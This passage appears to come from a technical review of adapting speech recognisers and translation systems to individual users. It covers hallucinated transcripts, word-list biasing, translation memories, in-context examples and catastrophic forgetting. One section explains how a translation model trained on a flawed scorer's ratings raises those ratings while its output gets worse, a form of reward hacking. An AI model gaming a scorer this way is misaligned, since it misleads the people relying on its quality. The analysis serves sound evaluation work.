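A system that decodes speech from brain signals instead of sound gave a more encouraging result. In *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025), its word error rate rose from 23.9% to 32.3% over five later test days without adaptation, but stayed between 22.9% and 24.0% with it. For text, Liu, Tian and colleagues report in *CTTA-T* (2025) that existing continual adaptation methods got worse as the subject matter changed, although their own method was more stable.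 Their tasks included question answering and sentiment analysis, but not translation. None of these experiments followed one person's dictation for months.

### Errors inherited from another recogniser

Pseudo-labels can also carry errors from one model to another. Developers often run Whisper on unlabelled recordings and train a new recogniser on the transcripts. Whisper's transcripts were used to train Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, and to build Granary, a collection of training data for NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet recognisers. A personal model built on such a recogniser could start with faults that its user's speech and corrections did not cause.

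Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, examines one possible inherited fault, Whisper's tendency to invent sentences when nobody is speaking. The large-v3 version wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and for 99.9% of 4,421 real recordings in which a voice detector had found no speech. A typical invention is "Thank you for watching". An earlier study that Zolkepli cites found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts of recordings collected for research on aphasia, a language disorder. These inventions were more common for speakers with long pauses, so the fault may particularly affect people who could benefit from a personal model.

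Companies usually filter hallucinated transcripts out of their training data. Zolkepli argues that this leaves the fault in place, because the new recogniser is never trained on a recording whose correct transcript is empty. Cutting recordings down to the spoken parts also hides the problem. A search for hallucinations kept 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube speech cut in this way, but 54.7% of those from AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube audio.

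The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper, Canary or Parakeet. Canary's developers also added recordings without speech to its training data. It is therefore unknown how much of Whisper's fault these recognisers have inherited.

Training on silence can make a recogniser less likely to write anything, including words that were really spoken. A Malaysian recogniser built from Whisper's turbo version wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 80.7% for turbo. But when synthetic voices spoke phrases that Whisper often invents, the Malaysian model recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for turbo.

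Zolkepli therefore trained 33 pairs of models on recordings without speech and some ordinary speech, and gave one model in each pair extra recordings of the commonly invented phrases. The extra recordings reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 47.8% of the real voice-free recordings, down from 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, up from 69.8%. However, its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

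A personal recogniser that trains on its own transcripts could repeat the problem on a smaller scale. If it outputs "thank you for watching" during a user's pause, the next update may train it to transcribe silence as that phrase. Leaving audio without detected speech out of the training data would prevent this, but would not teach the recogniser to leave pauses blank.

### Translations that a model scores

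A translation system can learn from its own output in a similar way. It generates several translations, scores each one and applies the same update as for user ratings, except that the reward r comes from a model instead of a person.

The simplest reward is the translation model's own log-probability for the translation:

r = log p(y | x, w)

Huang and colleagues show mathematically that training with this reward is entropy minimisation in another form. They tested the training on speech recognition, but the derivation applies to any model that writes one token at a time. A translation model rewarded for its own confidence can therefore become surer of a wrong translation, just as the recogniser became surer of "fifteen".

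Entropy minimisation can still improve translation. *SLM-TTA* (2025) adapts models that take speech as input and reports gains of 1.66 and 1.97 BLEU in its speech-translation tests. The adaptation did not use the reference translations, so the gains reflect better translations, not only higher confidence.

Scoring outputs with a separate model avoids rewarding the system simply for agreeing with itself. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) describes adapting the speech recognizer Whisper with rewards from CLAP, a model that scores how well a text matches a sound. But the system may then learn to produce outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

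Suppose a translation model produces a good translation 99% of the time and a faulty one 1% of the time, and the scorer rates the good one 0.80 but wrongly rates the faulty one 0.90. The average rating is 0.801. With these ratings as rewards, training gradually replaces the good translation with the faulty one, because the good one is 0.001 below average and the faulty one is 0.099 above it. The average rating rises as the translations get worse. Testing a few outputs before training might miss the problem, because the faulty translation is still rare then.

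In the eBay experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, training a translation model on a second model's predicted ratings raised those ratings but made the translations worse. A developer therefore needs a measure that the training did not use, such as comparison with human translations.

A system can also use a scorer without training on its ratings, by generating several translations and showing the user the highest-scoring one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of extra computation, which typically leaves no lasting change in the model, from learning that alters the model's state. The scorer may still pick a bad translation, but picking it does not make the model more likely to produce that translation again.

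## Personal word lists, translation memories and stored preferences

A system can adapt without retraining by storing each user's list of names, past translations or preferences and consulting them for each new request. The model's weights stay fixed, so mistakes cannot build up in them as they can in self-training. But a bad entry can cause the same error every time the system uses it, and even a correct entry can do harm if the system applies it in the wrong context.

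### How a word list changes a transcript

Contextual biasing gives a bonus to candidate transcripts that contain listed words. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *WeNet 2.0*, describe an open-source toolkit that chooses the transcript y with the highest score:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ × b(y)

Here x is the audio, b(y) is the bonus for listed words in the transcript, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. Because the score uses logarithms, a total bonus of B multiplies a transcript's probability by e^B relative to competing transcripts.

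*Adaptive Contextual Biasing for Transducer Based Streaming Speech Recognition* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a recogniser with "José" on its list may transcribe "O say can you see" as "José can you see". Suppose the recogniser gives "O say" a probability of 60% and "José" 5%. Any bonus above log(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5, inserts the name wrongly. Suppose the user then says "call José", and the recogniser gives "call Rosie" 50% and "call José" 10%. It will choose "José" only if the bonus is above log(0.50/0.10), or about 1.6. A bonus of 2 gets both sentences right, a bonus of 1 misses the real name, and a bonus of 3 inserts the false one. The gaps between these probabilities differ from one recording to the next, so no single bonus is always right.

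A recogniser builds its transcript piece by piece, dropping unlikely candidates as it goes, so it has to add the bonus for a listed name before the name is complete. *Contextual Biasing with the Knuth-Morris-Pratt Matching Algorithm* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system that adds about 2.3 to a candidate's score for each token that continues a match with a listed phrase. If the scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, this makes each matching token about ten times more probable relative to its rivals. If the next token breaks the match, the system removes the bonus.

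Some services let customers set the strength. Google Cloud's *Improve transcription results with model adaptation* suggests giving "fair" a larger boost than "fare" if it occurs more often in the customer's recordings. In its developer documentation, Google warns that a higher boost also makes false recognition more likely, and recommends finding the best value by trial and error.

### Names that nobody said

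Zhang and colleagues tested different bonuses on 107 Mandarin recordings that contained people's names and 107 that did not. The list contained all the names. The table shows character error rates.

| Bonus | Recordings with listed names | Recordings without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.94% | 7.45% |
| 3 | 11.11% | 7.45% |
| 5 | 7.65% | 7.45% |
| 7 | 6.17% | 7.57% |
| 10 | 6.54% | 8.06% |

A bonus of 5 halved the errors on recordings with names and did not increase errors on the others. Raising it from 7 to 10 increased errors in both groups.

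Ordinary speech suffered more in a Mandarin voice assistant that Xu and colleagues tested with a list of 50 words, mostly personal names. Their recogniser learned during training how to use a list, instead of adding a fixed bonus. The list reduced the character error rate from 15.75% to 6.93% on speech that contained the listed words, but raised it from 6.64% to 8.82% on about 10,000 ordinary requests. At those rates, the list reduces a user's total errors only if requests containing listed words make up at least a fifth of the user's speech, measured by length.

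Word lists can reduce recognition errors, but long lists do more harm than short ones. In the Google study by Wang and colleagues, a list of 265 entries that included the right contact lowered the word error rate (WER) on real requests to call someone from 14.7% to 7.8%. On synthesised general requests, such as questions about the weather, a list of 150 irrelevant phrases left the WER at 1.7%, but a list of 3,000 raised it to 2.3%.

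These figures cover every kind of error, not only inserted names. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, came closer to counting false insertions. They studied an oral history transcription tool whose operator supplies names, short biographies and a vocabulary of 34 local terms in a prompt. They tested it on 10.6 hours of old cassette interviews from Alaska and counted how many more times each listed term appeared in the output than in the corrected transcript.

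With OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the prompt raised the number of surplus terms from 18 to 48, or about three more per hour of audio. The model also recovered 75 more of the 961 genuine occurrences. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the surplus fell from 83 to 72, but the model became worse at some listed words. It correctly transcribed "Bennett", the name of a lake, 12 times without the prompt and only 2 times with it.

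The evidence that the prompt caused false insertions is weak. A preregistered test compared the surplus on each side of the cassettes and found no significant change for either model. The overall word error rate did not detectably improve either, partly because listed terms made up so little of the speech. Repeated runs of the same recordings could also differ in word error rate by more than the prompt changed it.

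### Deciding when a listed word applies

A recogniser can limit false insertions by using the list more selectively. Wang and colleagues increased the bonus only after words such as "call", "open" and "play", which often come before a name. This and a second biasing method together reduced the WER on real contact requests from 3.4% to 3.0%. On general requests with 3,000 irrelevant phrases, the WER rose from 2.4% to 2.5%.

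Xu and colleagues instead trained a detector to predict whether the user was saying a listed word, and switched the list off otherwise. With the best detector, the character error rate on ordinary requests fell from 8.82% to 6.97%, close to the 6.64% without a list. On speech with listed words, the rate was 7.02%, almost as good as with the list always on. The detector was less useful with long lists. In a separate English test with 100 listed words, it tended to leave the list on all the time.

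Another approach is to teach the recogniser that most of the list may be irrelevant. *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adding irrelevant words to the prompt during training. For each listed word, the model earns a reward if the word appears in both its output and the correct transcript, or in neither, so it gets no reward for a word it wrongly inserts or misses.

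Irrelevant words in a word list are a serious problem for speech language models, which take audio and written instructions together. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) compared three of these models with two versions of Whisper that they had trained to use word lists. The first version uses only the most relevant list entry at each step, while the second adds every entry to the recogniser's vocabulary. The table shows the error rate on rare listed words in YouTube recordings.

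| Recogniser | No list | Relevant words only | With 250 irrelevant words | The same list, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, most relevant entry | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% | Not tested |
| Whisper, extended vocabulary | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% | 8.7% |

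VibeVoice-ASR was the best recogniser when the list contained only relevant words, but adding 250 irrelevant ones made its error rate on the listed words almost seven times as high. Its overall WER rose only from 7.7% to 8.3% because the listed words were rare, so a developer who watched only the overall rate could easily miss this. The speech language models also did better with words near the start of the list, so two users with the same words in a different order could get different transcripts.

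To filter the lists, Huber and Waibel asked Qwen3-Omni whether each listed word was in the recording, and removed the words it rejected. This restored most of the accuracy. However, every word has to be checked separately against every recording, and on the YouTube test the filter removed about 6% of the listed words that people had said.

The two Whisper versions handled long lists much better, but the lists could still increase their errors. When none of the 250 listed words was relevant, the version with the extended vocabulary had an overall WER of 16.0% on recordings of company earnings calls, up from 13.5% without a list. Most of the extra errors that irrelevant words caused in this version were false insertions. This matters for dictation apps that automatically add corrected words to a personal dictionary, because the dictionary can keep growing while each sentence uses only a few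 of its entries.

### Looking up similar translations

A translation memory usually stores whole sentences. Nearest-neighbour translation also uses past translations, but it searches them for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. To build the store, a program runs the translation model over approved sentence pairs. For each token in the approved translation, the model produces a long list of numbers that represents the source sentence and the translation before that token. The program saves the list with the token, so a 20-token translation creates 20 entries.

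During translation, the program compares the model's current numbers with those in the store and retrieves the closest entries. An entry at distance d supports its token with weight e^(−d/T), where the setting T determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. After scaling the weights to add up to one, the program mixes the result with the model's own probabilities:

p = λ·p(memory) + (1 − λ)·p(model)

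Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The program retrieves two entries, a bad one at distance 2 and a good one at distance 24. With T = 10, their weights are 0.82 and 0.09, so the memory gives the wrong word 0.9 and the right one 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the final probabilities are:

right word: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40

wrong word: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

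The bad entry has overridden the model's correct output. The system will probably retrieve the same entry for the next similar sentence and repeat the mistake, even though the model's weights have not changed.

In this example, the system chooses the wrong word whenever λ is above about 0.38. A developer could prevent the error by choosing a smaller λ, but the store would then fail to correct the model in the opposite case, where the memory is right and the model is wrong by the same amounts. Reducing λ when the nearest entries are far away would protect against irrelevant memories, but it would not prevent this error, because the bad entry is a close match.

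### Speech samples in the request

Language models can adapt to a user's speech through examples in the prompt, much as they adapt to approved translations. The prompt contains recordings of the user with correct transcripts, followed by the new recording to be transcribed.

Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, tested this with Phi-4-Multimodal, a Microsoft model. Twelve example utterances, about 50 seconds of speech, cut the word error rate (WER) by a relative 19.7% on average, or 1.2 percentage points. Without one of the 36 speakers, whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%, the average fall would be about 0.6 points.

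A few examples could be worse than none. For people speaking English as a second language, one example raised the WER from 6.5% to 10.5%, and 12 examples lowered it only to 6.2%. Among Korean speakers, it rose from 4.2% without examples to 15.2% with five, then fell to 3.9% with 12. Roll and colleagues suggest that the first example may confuse the model because it has not learned this way of presenting the task. A product that starts with an empty store could therefore become less accurate for a new user before it improves.

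The examples did not always have to come from the person being transcribed. With four to six examples, the speaker's own recordings gave a WER of 4.5%, and recordings of someone else with the same variety of English gave 5.6%. With ten or more, the other person's recordings worked slightly better. The model may have learned more about an accent than about an individual voice. All the speech was read aloud and accurately transcribed, which examples saved from everyday dictation often would not be.

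For people with dysarthria, using the right speaker's recordings matters much more. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on many people's impaired speech. Some training prompts contained ten earlier recordings of the same speaker, so the model learned to use such examples. It can then adapt to a new user's recordings without further training. For speakers not in the training data, the WER was 16.3% without examples, 11.3% with five of the speaker's own recordings, and 18.8% with five recordings of a different speaker.

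The paper reports a 40% reduction from personal examples, but this compares the right speaker's recordings with the wrong speaker's. Compared with no examples, the reduction was 31%. The wrong speaker's recordings therefore gave worse results than no examples, which is direct evidence that irrelevant memories do harm. If two people share a dictation profile, one person's stored recordings could make recognition worse for the other in the same way.

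Choosing better examples could help further. When the researchers picked the five recordings whose wording was most similar to the new sentence, the WER fell to 9.9%. A real system could not choose examples this way, because it would need the correct transcript in advance.

Examples in the prompt have not fully replaced weights trained for each user. On a smaller test set, the model had a word error rate of 13.9% with 19 examples, compared with 17.5% for the shared recogniser that Tobin and colleagues tested and 11.3% for their separately trained personal models.

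### Remembering the edits that took effort

A translator may make thousands of corrections, far more than a prompt should contain, so a system has to choose which to include. *CHORUS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation tool that chooses them by the translator's estimated effort. Seven AI agents suggest changes, each focusing on one aspect of quality, such as accuracy, terminology or style. As the translator works, the tool saves each deletion or replacement and gives it an effort score. The score combines the length of the pause before editing, the editing time, the number of keystrokes, the number of redos and a language model's estimate of the translator's stress. The five edits with the highest scores go into later prompts as examples.

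Thirty professional English–Chinese translators worked 33.8% faster with CHORUS than with an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.3, and their translations had a BLEU score of 37.98, compared with 34.90 with the chatbot. The agents and the editing screen also differed from the chatbot, and the researchers did not test the parts separately, so the study does not show that the memory helped. Within each set of ten sentences, BLEU rose with CHORUS but stayed largely flat with the chatbot. The memory may have caused the rise, but the translators were also getting used to a new tool.

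CHORUS ranks edits by effort, which is an imperfect guide to what is worth remembering. Correcting a wrong dose in a medical text may take one keystroke, while an optional change of style may take a minute. Because the ranking doesn't consider similarity to the next sentence, the examples may also have little to do with that sentence.

CHORUS shows translators what it has learned in a panel called the Live Style Guide, which summarises their preferences and recurring corrections. This could help them notice when the system has misinterpreted an edit.

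### Reading, correcting and deleting entries

Because people can read and delete stored entries, they can test whether one caused an error. If a recogniser keeps writing a contact's name where nobody said it, the user can delete the name from the list and run the same recording again. If the error disappears, the entry was probably the cause. It is harder to test whether an error came from changes to the model's weights.

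This works only if someone notices the error, and few organisations could read every entry in a memory of millions of sentences. Old entries are a particular problem because they were correct when somebody approved them. Suppose a company changes its translation of a product term, and its memory has nine sentences with the old term and one with the new, all equally similar to the sentence being translated. A nearest-neighbour system would give the old term 90% of the memory's support, as in the example above, so adding one correction would not be enough. If a prompt contained both terms, the language model could use either. The company needs to find and replace the old entries. Someone could also plant a false entry.

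Deleting an entry does not always remove its effects. In a nearest-neighbour store, one sentence pair produces many entries, so the program must record which pair each entry came from to delete them all. The system may also have trained on the same data. Language Weaver's auto-adaptive grade, for example, trains on dictionary terms, so deleting a term might not remove its influence on the model. Automatic learning can also restore a deleted entry unless the software keeps a record of the deletion, as Wispr Flow does on desktop computers.

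Stored preferences can also have too little influence. In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared preferences in a prompt with preferences written into a language model's weights by small, targeted changes. In one example, a user mentions a shellfish allergy. Later in the conversation, the prompted model recommends crawfish and oysters, while the edited model still avoids shellfish. The researchers found that edited preferences held up better over long conversations, although one common editing method often failed when they rephrased the question.

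They did not test translation, but a similar problem could arise if a translator states a preferred term once at the start of a long session. A system could reduce this risk by adding the relevant preference to every request. The translator could still read and delete the preference, which would not be possible if it were trained into the model's weights.

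## What a system forgets when it adapts

Adding a word list or translation memory doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still do whatever it could do before. Fine-tuning does change them, and a model that improves on one person's speech can get worse at other things, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Google's training on new words caused only mild forgetting, but other experiments have produced much larger losses.

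### Why training on one user harms other abilities

A recogniser uses the same weights for every language, speaker and room. Fine-tuning calculates the gradient only from the new examples. If these are all one person's English dictation, training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on that dictation, without accounting for the effect on French, a colleague's voice or speech in a noisy café. Training will change a weight that French depends on heavily even if the change helps the dictation only slightly.

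The base model's long training has usually brought it close to the lowest error on general speech that small changes can reach. Near such a point, a tiny change in a weight does almost no harm, but the harm grows with the square of the distance. If weight i moves by dᵢ, the error on general speech rises by roughly:

½ × (F₁d₁² + F₂d₂² + …)

Here Fᵢ measures how sensitive the error on general speech is to changes in weight i. Suppose two weights have sensitivities of 10 and 0.1, and training moves both by 0.2. Moving the first adds 0.2 to the error, while moving the second adds only 0.002. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't measure F, so it treats the two weights alike. Forgetting is also hard to spot early because the added error grows with the square of the change, so ten equal updates in the same direction do about 100 times as much harm as one.

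### When one user would notice

Someone who always dictates alone, in a quiet room and on the same subject, may not notice what the model has lost until something changes, such as a guest joining the conversation. In *When Forgetting Looks Like Improvement*, Yu, Liu and Qian (2026) used 7.5 hours of two-person conversation to fine-tune a program that labels who is speaking. In recordings of meetings, the program then missed slightly less speech than before (22.9% instead of 24.9%), but the share of speech it assigned to the wrong person rose from 7.8% to 21.5%.

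In another set of conversations, recorded in noisy places, wrong assignments rose from 7.3% to 10.9%. The program also missed less speech, so its total error rate barely changed, from 42.6% to 43.4%. A developer who looked only at the total could have overlooked the increase in wrong assignments.

Adapting a recogniser to a new topic can make it worse at general speech. Pekarek Rosin and Wermter (2023), in *Replay to Remember*, fine-tuned a German version of Whisper on short voice commands from 30 people aged 50 to 99. The word error rate on the commands fell from 18.4% to 2.2%, but on general German speech it rose from 11.2% to 29.1%. A user who switched from giving commands to dictating a letter might do better with the original model.

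### Losing a second language

In *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026) adapted a small version of Whisper to three languages of Vanuatu. They had only about 3.6 hours of recordings for one of them, Lelepa. The table shows how well the model recognised Lelepa and English after training on Lelepa. The adapters use LoRA.

| Weights trained on Lelepa | Lelepa character error rate | English WER |
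|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 15.7% |
| All | 27.3% | 26.2% |
| Adapters in encoder and decoder | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| Adapters in decoder only | 34.7% | 18.3% |
| Adapters in encoder only | 29.9% | 31.3% |

Training only the decoder preserved English best but gave the worst results on Lelepa, while training only the encoder doubled the English error rate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that adapting the whole encoder destroys general knowledge of speech sounds. This cannot fully explain the results, because adapters in both parts did less harm than adapters in the encoder alone. Perhaps the encoder has to change less when the decoder can change too. The benefit of adapters is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different figures for English with adapters in both parts, 21.2% in one place and 18.9% in another.

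Training all the weights also raised error rates in other languages, with the WER for French going from 24.3% to 40.3% and the character error rate for Chinese from 34.6% to 45.0%.

Adapting a speech recognizer to a bilingual person with a speech disorder might make it more accurate in one of their languages but less accurate in the other. Tomanek and MacDonald got their best results for disordered speech by training encoder layers, and in the Lelepa experiment changes to the encoder alone did the most damage to English.

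Translation models also forget languages, and how much they forget depends largely on the amount of training. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned several models on some languages and tested them on translation directions that were not in the new data. With 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair, most results hardly changed. With 120,000, forgetting began to appear, and with 1.2 million it was severe. Larger models forgot less. These results are fairly reassuring for a single translator, who would need years to make 120,000 corrections. However, Etchegoyhen and colleagues found that small models that update after every sentence can deteriorate sooner.

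### Writing over silence

An adapted system can also forget abilities so basic that developers may not think to test them, such as recognizing when no one is speaking. Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 to transcribe Swiss German speech into Standard German, mainly using television recordings and their subtitles. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech. On silent input, this estimate was above 90% for the base model but only 8.8% for a version adapted with LoRA.

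During the silence before someone spoke, the adapted model wrote common phrases from its training data, such as "Es ist" ("It is") and "Ich habe" ("I have"). It recovered once the speech began. Zolkepli found that Whisper already tends to invent text when nobody is speaking, so the adaptation made a known weakness worse.

The likely cause is how Akeret cut the recordings. The training clips had a median of 0.04 seconds of silence at the start, while the test clips averaged 1.92 seconds. The model was therefore trained on almost no silence, and nothing in the gradient preserved its ability to recognise it. If the test clips had started as abruptly as the training clips, the fault would probably have gone unnoticed.

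Trimming the opening silence to 0.3 seconds removed seven of eight inventions of this kind and lowered the WER from 30.5% to 27.3%. This avoided the problem without restoring the lost ability. Akeret got better results by shrinking the adapter's effect. LoRA programs usually multiply the adapter's contribution by a fixed number m:

W′ = W + m × XYᵀ

After Akeret reduced the multiplier m from 2 to 0.2, the final models invented no text in the tests. Akeret considers the large multiplier the root cause of the earlier inventions, but also introduced larger batches and several other safeguards against overfitting in the same training run, so the change in m may not fully explain the improvement.

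### Taking smaller steps

Since the harm grows with the distance the weights move, the simplest remedy is a lower learning rate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, trained three speech language models on 387 hours of five Chinese dialects and tested them on Mandarin. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one model, FireRed-LLM, learned the dialects and kept its Mandarin almost unchanged. At ten times that rate, it learned the dialects about equally well but became permanently worse at Mandarin. At 100 times the original rate, all three models failed on both the dialects and Mandarin.

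At the middle rate, recognition also broke down within the first few updates, though two of the three models then recovered. The standard measure of training error reflected the breakdown only weakly. Personalizing a model for only three to five steps could therefore leave it at its worst. When Wang and colleagues altered the early updates to avoid the breakdown, Mandarin recognition still declined later, so preventing a sudden failure does not prevent slow forgetting.

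### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so that the gradient also reflects the abilities worth keeping. Pekarek Rosin and Wermter combined replay with frozen layers. Training only the last six layers of the encoder and of the decoder reduced the word error rate (WER) on general German from 29.1% to 24.5%. Adding 10% of old examples reduced it to 18.1%, still well above the original 11.2%, while the WER on the commands stayed at 3.0%.

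More recent work has used larger shares of old material. In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation*, Bañeras-Roux, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) adapted a recogniser to conversations about banking and filled half of each training batch with old material. This limited the loss of accuracy on the original test, whereas training only on new recordings clearly increased the errors there.

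Replay takes extra storage and computation, and it can undo some of the adaptation. When Yu and colleagues added old recordings to the training of their speaker-labelling program, the number of training steps rose by 88%. Wrong assignments in meetings fell from 21.5% to 8.6%, though some of the added recordings came from the same collection as the test recordings. Fine-tuning without replay had reduced the total error rate on mock medical consultations from 19.2% to 8.4%, but with replay the rate was 19.4%.

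The old examples may also be unavailable. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes replay as the most effective remedy but notes that developers rarely have the data used to train a modern base model. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replaying text that only approximates the original training data still cut forgetting in language models to about a third. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions cut it to less than a seventh, with little overhead.

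### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly to move the weights that matter most to earlier abilities. It adds a penalty to the error on the new examples:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) × [F₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …]

Here w* denotes the weights before the update. The penalty is the earlier estimate of harm multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the protection. The program estimates each Fᵢ from gradients on old examples, and the developer can then delete those examples. Deleting them is useful where the law limits how long a company may keep recordings, as it does for children's data in the European Union and the United States.

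EWC stores two extra numbers for each trained weight, its old value and its importance. For Google's recogniser with 117 million weights, that would take about 0.9 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per number, which is a lot for a phone. If λ is too high, the model learns less from the user.

Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR*, trained Whisper on ten successive batches of children's speech, with some of the speakers changing each time. After the first batch, the word error rate on other children was 21.4%. After the last, it was 22.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 21.1% with EWC and 21.3% with synaptic intelligence, a similar method that measures each weight's importance during training. But all three error rates stopped changing after the fourth batch, which suggests that later training hardly altered the models. The experiment is therefore weak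 evidence about how well these methods prevent forgetting over many updates.

### Do adapters prevent forgetting?

An adapter leaves the base weights intact, so removing it restores the original model. But while it is switched on, it affects how the model processes all audio. Even an adapter with few trained parameters can change the model's behaviour a great deal, as Akeret's experience with silence suggests.

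Evidence from other kinds of models is more favourable to LoRA. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a text classifier that learned several tasks in turn forgot 24.2% with full fine-tuning and 1.7% with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.3% instead of 64.8%), so it seems to have forgotten less partly because it learned less. In translation, Liu and Niehues found no clear advantage for LoRA over full fine-tuning.

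The broadest comparison for speech suggests the opposite. In *Parameter-Efficient Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026) trained a multilingual recogniser first on Dutch from the Netherlands and then on Dutch from Belgium. The table shows word error rates after both rounds.

| Method | English | German | Spanish | Dutch (Netherlands) | Dutch (Belgium) |
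|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 45.7% | 37.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 24.3% | 57.3% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| LoRA | 41.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% | 28.9% | 14.7% |
| LoRA with EWC | 23.9% | 60.5% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 17.0% |
| LoRA with averaging | 16.4% | 20.6% | 15.1% | 27.2% | 19.0% |
| CSSVD | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.4% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| A separate model for each task | 13.4% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 22.4% | 13.6% |

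Plain LoRA trained only 9.3 million weights, compared with 244.8 million in full fine-tuning, but caused about twice as much forgetting, possibly because the researchers chose learning rates by results on the new speech, without regard to forgetting. EWC reduced LoRA's forgetting by 48%. Although the researchers could calculate the importance of weights only from English recordings, Spanish benefited about as much as English. Results in German remained very poor.

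Averaging the new weights with the old, much as Google did with its checkpoints, reduced forgetting by 90%. The best method, CSSVD, is the researchers' own. It writes each table of weights as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

CSSVD adjusts only the weakest 40% of the patterns in the model's weights, then averages the result with the old weights. The strongest 60%, which presumably carry most of the model's general ability, stay unchanged.

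The trade-off between learning new speech and retaining old speech was sharper when the new speech was more unusual. In a second experiment, the last round used strongly dialectal Flemish, on which the unadapted model had a WER of 86.0%. LoRA reduced this to 29.9% but left the WER for English at 90.5%. CSSVD kept the English WER at 15.3% but reduced the dialect's WER only to 59.2%. A person with a very unusual voice may face the same trade-off, because these protections limit adaptation more when the model has to change more.

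The Pacific study also shows why we need to judge forgetting together with learning. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on Nafsan and then on Lelepa, full fine-tuning kept the word error rate for Nafsan almost constant, at 45.7%, but left Lelepa at 83.7%. LoRA did better on Lelepa, at 68.6%, but the error rate for Nafsan rose from 53.2% to 84.4%. Two variants of LoRA, one designed to keep successive updates from interfering with each other, did no better.

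### Staying close to the original model

Distillation trains a model to reproduce another model's output. To limit forgetting, a program can use the original model as the teacher and add a penalty for disagreeing with it:

L(w) = L_new(w) + λ × D(p, p_original)

D measures how much the two models' probabilities differ for the same audio. This method needs no old recordings, but it also runs the original model on every training example, and it protects only the abilities that those examples exercise. In Akeret's study, distillation from the original Whisper eliminated invented text on all 5,750 test clips, but the word error rate remained at about 27.5%, compared with 25.6% for the best fully fine-tuned model.

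A program can also store the original model's output instead of recomputing it. *REDDIT* (2026) describes training a recogniser on new targets to correct its timestamps, and on the frozen base model's stored predictions for the rest of the transcript.

In *Continual Learning for On-Device Speech Recognition Using Disentangled Conformers*, Diwan, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested distillation and other remedies on individual speakers, using an early benchmark called LibriContinual. They built it from audiobooks read by 118 people, with ten minutes to ten hours of training speech for each. They tested each personal model on other books read by the same person and on general recordings of other people.

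They also designed a recogniser for the task, the DisConformer, which has a shared core and a set of extra parts. During the original training, the core learns to work both alone and with random selections of the extra parts. To adapt to a speaker, the program freezes the core and trains a few of the extra parts. The table shows the results for one version with ten hours of speech per reader.

| Method | Weights trained | WER, same reader | WER, other people (harder recordings) |
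|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no adaptation | None | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.6 million | 4.8% | 17.8% |
| Full fine-tuning with distillation | 26.6 million | 4.9% | 14.9% |
| Top layer only | 1.8 million | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| DisConformer | 2.1 million | 4.9% | 8.2% |

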